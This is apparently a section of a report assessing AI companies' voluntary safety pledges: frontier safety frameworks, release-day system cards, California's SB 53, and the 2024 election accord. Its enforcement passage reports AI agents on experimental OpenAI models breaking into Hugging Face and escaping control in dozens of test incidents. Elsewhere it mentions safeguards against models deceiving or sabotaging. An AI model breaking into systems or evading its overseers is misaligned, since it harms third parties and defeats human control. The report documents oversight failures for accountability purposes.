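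The replacement for the thresholds also drew criticism. To deploy a model despite the risk of misalignment, meaning that the model might pursue aims its developers did not intend, xAI required it to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, argues that this benchmark has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment and adds that xAI had not replied to the criticism. xAI has since changed the framework, most recently on June 30, 2026.

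### The companies that published nothing

None of the six missing companies has given a clear public reason, though their circumstances suggest some.

Zhipu has come closest to a reply. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* reported that the company had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk, but six months later there was still no framework. Zhipu does not seem to be avoiding the subject, since it answered the institute's 2026 survey and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. No corporate leader from the other eight companies in the index signed. The institute says Zhipu defers to government guidance on existential safety. If the company sees the Chinese government as the right audience for its safety plans, it may attach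 little importance to the promise it made at a summit in Seoul.

Mistral may have a framework that the public cannot see. It signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories whose models pose systemic risks must give the EU's AI Office a framework. If Mistral has written one, it could publish an edited copy with very little work. A framework that only a regulator can read would not fulfill this item in the Seoul pledge, because the companies promised to publish theirs. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey.

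Inflection had the best excuse for missing the deadline. Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff in March 2024, two months before the company signed. Yet the UK government's press release for the launch includes a statement, attributed to the third founder, Reid Hoffman, that Inflection looked forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" in France.

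A company that has stopped building leading models has a weak defence for publishing no framework. It could argue that it no longer owes one because the Seoul text applies only to "frontier AI", defined as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But seven of the twelve companies with a framework are outside the group of five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capabilities, and Cohere, Naver and Magic all wrote one. A company with no frontier models could also have said so in a paragraph on its website and promised to publish a framework before building any.

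### How The Midas Project graded the documents

The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker gave each of the sixteen original signatories a letter grade based on the quality of its written policy and any evidence of whether the company was following it. The grades are one watchdog group's opinion, and they don't measure whether companies published on time.

Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. According to The Midas Project, ten of the sixteen companies did not publicly fulfil every component of the promise. If those ten include the six companies that received an F, the other four, including Meta and xAI, published something that lacked at least one component. The remaining six companies fulfilled every component, but none received a grade above B-.

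The most common fault the tracker found was vague and incomplete risk thresholds, which appeared at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited many of the policies with addressing serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously or deceive their developers.

Some frameworks also contained escape clauses. Meta promised to secure its most dangerous models against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Both documents would pass a check that looked only for a security section, but the Seoul text has no exception for safeguards that cost too much or that competitors have not adopted.

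### What the twelve frameworks contain

The most detailed study of the frameworks' contents is by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

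Each score runs from 0%, when the framework does not mention a practice, to 100%, when its description of the practice leaves little room for improvement. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two others then checked the results for consistency.

The overall scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an aspirational standard, and many of their criteria go beyond the Seoul pledge, which doesn't mention an executive risk officer or an internal audit. The scores therefore don't measure how much of the pledge each company delivered.

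METR's December 2025 survey comes closer to testing the pledge itself because it records which frameworks contain particular elements. Three of these are central to the Seoul text: capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. The next table shows METR's findings alongside the scores from Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Halts deployment | Halts development | Content score |
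|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
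| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the twelve frameworks have all three elements, so just six of the twenty signatories have a framework that does. Those six also have the highest content scores, although Microsoft ties with Amazon. METR and SaferAI read the documents separately and asked different questions, so this agreement makes both sets of results more credible. By July 2026 four of the six companies had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

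Reviewers disagreed about Meta. The Midas Project listed it among the companies that had missed a component, whereas METR found all three elements in Meta's framework.

Cohere published a framework, so METR counts it among the twelve. But the document mostly concerns harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code. Cohere explicitly left out nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of models replicating themselves, saying research on them was immature. That view of the science is defensible, but the result is still hard to call a framework "focused on severe risks". How much it differs from IBM's summary of governance practices, which METR does not count, is a matter of judgement.

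#### The weakest parts

The frameworks fall furthest short of the Seoul text on thresholds. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain them, but eight of the twelve companies score 10% or less for expressing them in numbers. A typical framework refers to "meaningful uplift", the extra help that a model would give an attacker, without specifying how much help is meaningful. An outsider can't tell when a model has crossed such a threshold, which is the problem the note in the pledge was meant to prevent. OpenAI did better with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if OpenAI can make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep that up for several months.

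The conditions for halting development are not much firmer. No company scores above 50% for having a clear policy of stopping development until its safeguards are adequate. Meta commits to stopping only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the commitment could lapse if a rival has an equally dangerous model. xAI writes in its framework that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

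Three other areas had very low scores:

- Nine companies score 0% for looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and the rest score no more than 10%.
- Every company scores below 25% for defining how much risk it is willing to accept.
- The median score for measures against losing control of a model is 6%.

Companies have some excuse for the last of these, because researchers have not worked out how to control a highly capable model that resists control. They have less excuse on governance, where a company that matched the best provision already published on each criterion would score 75%, while the median score is 20%. Naming an executive responsible for risk takes no scientific breakthrough, yet nine companies score 0% on it and only Anthropic describes such a post in detail. Much of what is missing would therefore take little effort to add, and the companies could copy the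 wording from one another.

A company that copied the best provision on each of the 65 criteria would score 54% overall. On 16 of the criteria, the best provision comes from a company outside the five leaders. Nvidia, for example, scores only 16% overall but has the best section on risk culture, which includes regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

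Readers should treat some of the scores with caution. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The paper also gives three different figures for the best attainable score on risk analysis: 39%, 30% and 28%. Only 39% is consistent with the overall figure of 54%. More importantly, the study takes the documents at face value, so its scores, like the White House scores, can overrate or underrate a company.

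The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index has similar results, but it isn't fully independent because it uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. A separate panel of experts decided the grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-. xAI, which had published a framework, got a D, only one step above Zhipu and Alibaba. Those two companies have no published framework and each got a D-, largely because of the Chinese regulations that apply to them.

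#### Changes without reasons

The Seoul text also requires companies to explain changes of approach publicly, which takes little effort, but Stelling and colleagues found that two companies had neglected to do so. xAI did not clearly justify the changes between its draft and its final version. In the third version of its framework, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It had defined one threshold as roughly doubling the pace of AI progress from 2020 to 2024, but now referred only to "historical rates". It also allowed itself to take competitors' risks into account when deciding whether to deploy a model.

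Google DeepMind may have had good reasons for each change, and its internal practice may not have changed. But outsiders cannot tell without an explanation like the one Anthropic published with its 2026 revision.

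## Publishing a test report with each new model

A company can write a safety framework once, when its staff have time, but every important release calls for a new report on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google calls these reports model cards. OpenAI and Anthropic usually call theirs system cards because they also cover the safeguards built around the model.

Publishing a report with every new model is a stricter test than meeting the Seoul deadline, because a company has to do it repeatedly. Companies often choose launch dates with rivals in mind, and the people who test the model and approve the report have to finish by then. They can't do the work months ahead because the final model doesn't exist yet. A company with a 90% chance of publishing each report on time has only about a 35% chance of publishing ten in a row on time (0.9^10), so one late report is weaker evidence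 against a company than a missing framework.

### What the companies agreed to, and the gaps in it

The White House text of 2023 is the most specific. In it, companies promised to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations, significant limitations in performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A company may hold back results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The text has no due date and no definition of "significant".

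The phrase "within scope" is harder to interpret. It limits the promise to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. The wording allows two readings of "current". If it means July 2023, most of the large models released in 2025 are in scope. If it means the time of each release, a company owes a report only when its new model is more powerful than everything on the market, so a company that is always in second place never owes one.

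Two later pledges are looser about reports. In October 2023, Google and other companies committed to a voluntary code from the G7 group of large economies. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote a passage in which the companies promise to tell the public what their advanced systems can and can't do and which uses suit them, but the passage doesn't tie this reporting to each release. The 2024 Seoul text commits companies to testing a model before deploying it, but its promise to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of the commitments sets no date for telling the public the results.

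Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text exempts "experimental" or "preview" releases. Google introduced both terms when it launched a model without a report.

### Ten releases and their reports

The table counts days from the date the public, including paying subscribers, could first use the model. The dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the activist group PauseAI with links to archived copies of the model card. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was released on February 5, 2026, which is also the date on OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, writes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same day with a 212-page system card. The remaining dates are the companies' own, except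 for the Llama 4 report, which Nolan and Kahn were already discussing on April 9.

| Model | Company | Public access | Report | Gap in days | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | OpenAI | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 | Late |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 | Late |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 5, 2025 | By April 9, 2025 | 4 at most | Prompt, but brief |
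| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 14, 2025 | None | None published | Not delivered; OpenAI disputes that it was due |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 22, 2025 | May 22, 2025 | 0 | On time |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 | Late |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | 0 | On time |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 18, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 0 | On time |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 5, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | 0 | On time |
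| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 5, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | 0 | On time |

Here, a report is "late" if it was published after public access to the model began. The voluntary pledges don't specify a number of days, so a company can dispute the label, as Google did.

The ten releases are not a random sample, so we can't conclude from the table that companies miss four reports in ten. The misses are in the table because people complained about them, and companies also release many smaller variants that few outsiders track.

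Comparing releases by the same company is more useful. OpenAI published a test report on launch day for GPT-5, its flagship, but published late for Deep Research, a research tool built on one of its models, and not at all for GPT-4.1, a model for software developers. This suggests that OpenAI has a working process for its main models but doesn't always apply it to other products. That doesn't explain Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4, because each was its company's leading model at launch. Google's record on its flagships did improve within the year.

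A report published promptly can still lack detail. Nolan described Meta's model card for Llama 4 as about as brief and limited in detail as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a later, fuller report reveals a problem, Google can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but Meta cannot recall Llama 4 because it lets anyone download the weights.

In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute also graded how well companies assess the risks of their flagship models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, although by then all three had published reports on launch day. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-. The institute found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research.

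### Google's 22 days

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free of charge on March 25, 2025, and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google published nothing about safety testing that day. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune magazine that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental".

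Google published the card on April 16, when it renamed the model a "preview". According to PauseAI, the preview was essentially the same as the earlier version. One AI governance expert called the six-page card "meager". A longer report followed in late June.

Google's account is hard to reconcile with the delay. If its staff had finished the tests before March 25, they already had the results and could have written and approved a short summary within days. If they hadn't finished, Google left out something important in its statement about testing before release. They may have finished the tests and been waiting for lawyers, which would make the delay more a failure of planning than of safety, but Google didn't offer that explanation.

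The "experimental" label could be a fair reason to delay a test report if a company gives an unfinished model to a few testers, but it is a weak one when anyone can use the model for free. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later.

#### The letter from parliamentarians

In August 2025 PauseAI published the open letter in which sixty British parliamentarians called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to define deployment clearly, set a timetable for publishing safety evaluations with all future models, name the government agencies and outside testers involved in each release, and give exact dates for the testing. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated their commitments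 "as optional".

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through checks "by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. In the reply as Nolan quotes it, the company neither accepted nor rejected the proposed timetable.

In its background paper, PauseAI accuses Google of breaking two Seoul commitments. The first accusation, which is much weaker than the second, concerns the promise to assess risks before deployment. PauseAI argues that Google violated the "spirit" of this promise by publishing its report late. But the promise is about testing, and a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late. Google maintains that it tested in time.

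The second accusation concerns the promise to explain how outsiders, such as governments, take part. Nolan and Kahn asked Google in April whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, and Google didn't answer. The first model card contained nothing about external testing. On April 28 Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them, and PauseAI found no names in the later technical reports either.

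Google could have kept this promise with one sentence in April, but it didn't publicly name the British institute until August, five months after releasing the model. It also told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March 25 release. The Seoul text permits this, since it lets a company involve outsiders as little as it likes if it explains what it does. But a reader of Google's August statement could easily have thought that the government had checked the model before its release.

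### How OpenAI and xAI explained their gaps

OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its other systems, including o3 and o4-mini, outperform it on many benchmarks. This argument works if the frontier in the White House commitments moves as new models are released, but fails if it is fixed at July 2023, because GPT-4.1 was stronger than the original GPT-4. A less capable model should also be easier to report on, since OpenAI could have explained in a page or two which tests it had skipped and why.

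Whether OpenAI kept its pledge with Deep Research depends on what counts as a public release. OpenAI first offered the tool only to subscribers on its most expensive plan and published the system card 23 days later, as it extended access to cheaper plans. The first subscribers were paying customers, and the White House text doesn't exempt releases limited to a more expensive plan, although a company could argue that the first stage was a limited trial.

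xAI had the longest delay in the table. In July 2025 researchers at rival companies publicly criticized it for releasing Grok 4 without safety documentation. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. For six weeks outsiders had to take this on trust. xAI dated the model card August 20, the same day as its overdue safety framework, so it may have treated both documents as one project.

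Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to meet "even their most basic safety and transparency commitments" were releasing models too quickly. A report could also be late because of poor coordination, even if there was enough time for testing. In either case, Bankston's proposed remedy is for lawmakers to make the requirement clear and enforce it.

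### What changed under California law

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a frontier model, whether it is new or a substantially changed version of an earlier one. A system card or model card satisfies the requirement if it contains the required information.

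Every developer covered by the law must publish seven basic facts:

- its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages that the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

A large developer (one with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year) must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must describe how involved outside evaluators were and what else it did to follow its safety framework. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of the ways the law lists, such as through weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping control.

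SB 53 is stricter than the White House pledge about timing but requires companies to report less. They don't have to report bias, ordinary limitations or the full results of adversarial tests. A smaller developer can comply without publishing any test results. The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that publishes nothing breaks the law but faces no penalty under the act's penalty clause.

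Several of the earlier excuses would now be harder to use. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, whatever the company calls the release. Releases mainly for developing or evaluating the model are exempt, but Google would have struggled to fit a free public release into that exception. OpenAI could no longer excuse GPT-4.1 by pointing to its own stronger models, because the definition of a frontier model doesn't depend on comparisons with other models. A company must also describe and justify any redactions, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Outsiders can now see that something is missing and why, which helps with a problem in scoring voluntary pledges.

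However, each large developer still decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, just as it decided which models were "significant". It now explains in its own framework, publicly and in advance, how it makes that decision.

#### The computing threshold

The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lawmakers presumably chose a numerical threshold to avoid arguments over what "frontier" means. But outsiders can't measure how much computing power a company used, and the threshold quickly became outdated.

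On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than this. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the figures include the later stages of training. If so, California did not require a transparency report for most of the year's Claude models.

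A commenter on that post guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 all fell below the threshold. If so, Anthropic voluntarily published the 212-page card for Opus 4.6 on launch day, in a year when reporting had supposedly become compulsory. The voluntary pledges would then still matter for models that the law was meant to cover.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published its report on GPT-5.3-Codex on time, but within a week of the model's release the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53, the first public allegation under that law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this classification triggered the framework's special safeguards, which are designed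 to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group saw no evidence that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the launch.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported on February 10 that OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. In its view, the framework required the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified this in the system card. Its tests and internal Safety Advisory Group had found that the model lacked such autonomy.

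Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project also questioned whether OpenAI could know that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and that it relied on substitute tests.

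OpenAI may explain what it meant by its own policy, and its reading has some logic, since a model that cannot act alone for long has less chance to do damage. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI settled the meaning of a safeguard in the same document that announced a model the safeguard might have held back. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. SB 53 lets a company change its framework but requires it to publish a material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Whether this requirement applied depends on whether the system card changed the rule or only explained it.

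Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little: a company chooses its own plan, may change it, and must not violate it or lie about it. Prompt reporting also made the company easier to criticize here. The watchdog could compare the model with the framework within days because OpenAI had published its risk classification and reasoning, and a vaguer report would have given critics less evidence.

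#### Enforcement so far

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so The Midas Project could complain but not take OpenAI to court. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The allegation has no publicly known outcome.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over a different matter. That July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described a formal investigation of the incident and broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with state law. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable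 Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it monitored its experiments and failed to follow its internal policies.

The state brought the case under its older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

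Publishing a system card with every new model would not have revealed those incidents, because companies must publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, and the agents were running on models still being tested. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of their risk assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but exempts those summaries from public records requests.

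In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thinks it was a mistake that the law didn't cover the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had asked the state to strengthen the law after the break-in.

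By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. It must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

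## Corporate AI principles and industry accords

Corporate AI principles usually list a company's values without promising a document, act or date, so outsiders have little to compare with the company's conduct. If a company has promised a safety framework or a test report, outsiders can tell when it is missing.

### How many principles can an outsider check?

Schrantz (2025), answering an inquiry on Amazon's behalf, listed eight dimensions of responsible AI that the company follows, including fairness, safety, governance and transparency. Google's 2018 AI principles listed seven aims, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI application that Google would not pursue, including weapons.

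The table shows how many statements in these texts name something an outsider could mark as done or not done from public evidence. For comparison, it includes the accord on AI and elections that technology companies signed in Munich in 2024. The counts are judgements, and a more generous reader might add one or two.

| Text | Statements | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's dimensions of responsible AI | 8 | 0 |
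| Google's aims for AI, 2018 | 7 | 0 |
| Google's list of uses it would not pursue, 2018 | 4 | 0 |
| Goals of the Munich election accord, 2024 | 7 | 0 |
| Steps in the Munich election accord, 2024 | 8 | 2 |

Among the principles, Google's list of excluded uses came closest to being checkable. A published weapons contract could have shown that Google had broken its pledge, but nobody outside the company could have confirmed that Google was keeping it. In the accord, outsiders can check two steps, being open with the public and supporting public awareness, because both leave public evidence.

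A promise is testable only if some possible fact would show that it had been broken. If an Amazon product treated one group of customers unfairly, Amazon could reply that fairness remains one of its dimensions of responsible AI and that it is working on the problem. That reply would be consistent with the principle, and so would almost anything else Amazon did.

Palantir offered principles in place of a concrete item. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked the company how it was meeting the White House commitments. On the commitment to public reporting, Palantir pointed to its ethics principles, especially "Acknowledge technology's limits" and "Don't solve problems that shouldn't be solved". It said these guide all its work. That may well be true, but an outsider can't learn from them which limits Palantir has found or which problems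 it has refused to solve. A short list of either would provide that information.

Companies can back their principles with evidence that is simple to check. LG AI Research publishes an annual report on how it applies its AI ethics principles, so anyone can notice if a year is missing. Amazon's cloud division obtained accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Outsiders can confirm that the certificate exists, though it doesn't prove that any product is fair. Stability AI introduced a responsible development policy in September 2024 but kept it internal, so the public can't check the company's description of it.

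Naming a responsible executive would be easier still, though most frontier companies don't do even this in their safety frameworks.

### What companies promised in Munich

Twenty companies announced the election accord at the Munich Security Conference on February 16, 2024, a year when more than 40 countries were due to hold elections. OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) describes apparently AI-generated audio that had already impersonated President Biden and discouraged Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* now lists 27 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, X, the chip designer Arm and the software company Intuit.

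*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024) covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that misrepresent candidates or election officials, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. It excludes research demonstrations and products mainly for businesses. The companies committed to eight steps "through 2024", including developing tools such as watermarks, assessing their models, detecting and addressing deceptive content, and being open with the public about these efforts.

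Most of the agreement's steps are hedged. Companies would be "working toward" attaching machine-readable labels "as appropriate" and "seeking to" detect deceptive content. OPB noted that the agreement largely described work already under way, so a company could meet much of it by carrying on as before.

The signatories also did not agree on a date for reporting progress, a way to measure it or anyone to check it. The Munich Security Conference, which convened them, coordinates the signatories and held discussions about the accord in November 2024 and February 2025, according to its *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. But the accord gave the conference no role in auditing the signatories. Brennan Center (2024) called the pledges "entirely unenforceable" soon after the companies made them.

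### Who reported progress

Signatories had three opportunities to report. The counts below come from Brennan Center's (2025) company-by-company ratings and the statements in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*.

| Request | Made by | Signatories that reported |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, May 2024 | Senator Mark Warner | 22 of the 26 he contacted |
| Website update, September 2024 | The accord's own website | 14 of 27 |
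| Email, December 2024, with replies due January 16, 2025 | Brennan Center | 11 of 27, plus two through a parent company |

The two in the last row are LinkedIn and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The Brennan Center says it received twelve replies to its email. The correspondence it published contains twelve, but one is from Palantir, which had signed the White House commitments but not the accord.

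ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, replied the day it received the request, with a few lines and a link to an update it had published in October. LG replied on January 13, and Arm, Inflection, OpenAI and TikTok replied on the due date. Google replied a day later, Stability AI on January 21, Microsoft on January 22 and Amazon on January 28. Gen, a cybersecurity company, also replied.

The late replies mean little. The request gave the deadline as "Monday, January 16th", but January 16th was a Thursday, and the Brennan Center agreed to give Microsoft and Stability AI more time. Amazon said its reply was late because several staff had been unexpectedly absent.

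Thirteen signatories did not answer the email: Adobe, Anthropic, IBM, Intuit, McAfee, Meta, NetApp, Nota, Snap, Trend Micro, Truepic, X and Zefr. Another signatory, TrueMedia, closed two days before the deadline. The companies that didn't answer broke no commitment, since no signatory had promised to answer a policy institute, and Adobe, Anthropic and Meta had reported on both earlier occasions. Whether a company ever reported anything is a fairer test, and only NetApp and Zefr gave no account on any of the three occasions. Warner's office had not written to Zefr.

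### What the Brennan Center concluded

The Brennan Center published its review, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, on February 13, 2025. For each request, it rated a company's report on each of the eight steps as meeting, partly meeting or not meeting the commitment, then kept the company's best rating for each step. According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the reviewers assumed good faith and did not verify any claims. They marked a step as not applicable if it didn't suit a company's products. Arm, for example, didn't need a policy on deceptive content.

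| Step | Met | Partly met | Not met or not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop technology such as watermarks | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Assess models for election risks | 6 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Detect deceptive content | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Address deceptive content | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Share practices and tools with other companies | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Be open with the public | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
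| Engage with civil society and experts | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Support public awareness | 10 | 4 | 13 | 0 |

The table counts Amazon as "not met" for public awareness, the rating the reviewers gave both of its reports. The last entry in Amazon's row of composite scores is "Commitment met", which doesn't match those two ratings.

Being open with the public is probably the cheapest of the eight steps, but it has the lowest success rate. Only six of the 23 companies it applied to (26%) met it. Detecting deceptive content takes engineers and moderators, yet 12 of 25 companies (48%) met that step.

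Part of that gap comes from strict scoring. In the accord, companies promised openness, "for instance" by publishing their policies, giving updates on research "or" informing the public about other actions. ElevenLabs had published a policy against election misinformation, but the Brennan Center rated it as partly meeting the step because it hadn't addressed publishing data on removals or updates on research. GitHub changed its published rules in April 2024 to restrict tools for making disinformation, but the Brennan Center gave it no credit for openness. Under the accord's wording, both companies have a good case that they delivered. Counting the partial ratings as delivery gives 14 of 23.

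Other ratings were lenient. Inflection organized its reply around the White House commitments and never mentioned elections, but the reviewers still rated it as meeting one step of the accord and partly meeting six. Google's email referred the Brennan Center to its September update on the accord. The reviewers had rated that update as only partly meeting the step on public awareness, but rated the email as fully meeting it. This didn't change Google's final result, because its earlier letter to Warner had already met the step.

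The Brennan Center concluded that companies had enjoyed the goodwill from signing without having to account for what they did next. It also found that independent observers often couldn't verify the progress companies reported, and that voluntary commitments were no substitute for enforceable rules. The response rates support the first conclusion well. But the ratings can't show how many companies neglected the work itself, because 65.5% of the "not met" ratings across the three requests went to companies that had submitted no report. The Brennan Center acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election in 2024.

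### The companies' own account

Several companies described substantial work. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of leading American politicians in the month before the US election. In the same month, about a million ChatGPT answers directed people to an official voting website. Meta labelled AI-generated images and required advertisers to disclose AI content in certain political ads. McAfee released a detector for AI-generated audio in August 2024.

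The numbers are hard to interpret without a common measure. OpenAI's figure doesn't show how many requests got through. TikTok said it found over 97% of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity policies before anyone reported them. Those policies cover more than AI content, and the percentage excludes videos that TikTok missed. In September 2024 Microsoft counted more than 4,700 participants in its training sessions for political groups, but in January it wrote of "over three thousand". Outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft was counting different sessions.

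Some of the evidence had little to do with the accord. LG cited ChatEXAONE, an AI assistant it had launched to make its employees more productive, because the assistant names its sources. It also cited an AI ethics course with UNESCO that was due to launch in 2026, well after the accord's steps had expired.

Warner seems to have become more critical of such pledges. In August 2024, his office thanked the signatories for their "thoughtful engagement" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2024). In letters to technology companies ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, Warner (2026) called voluntary efforts, including the accord, "imperfect and no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation" and asked for new public commitments. The companies had committed to the accord's steps only through 2024, so a company that did nothing about the midterms would not be breaking it.

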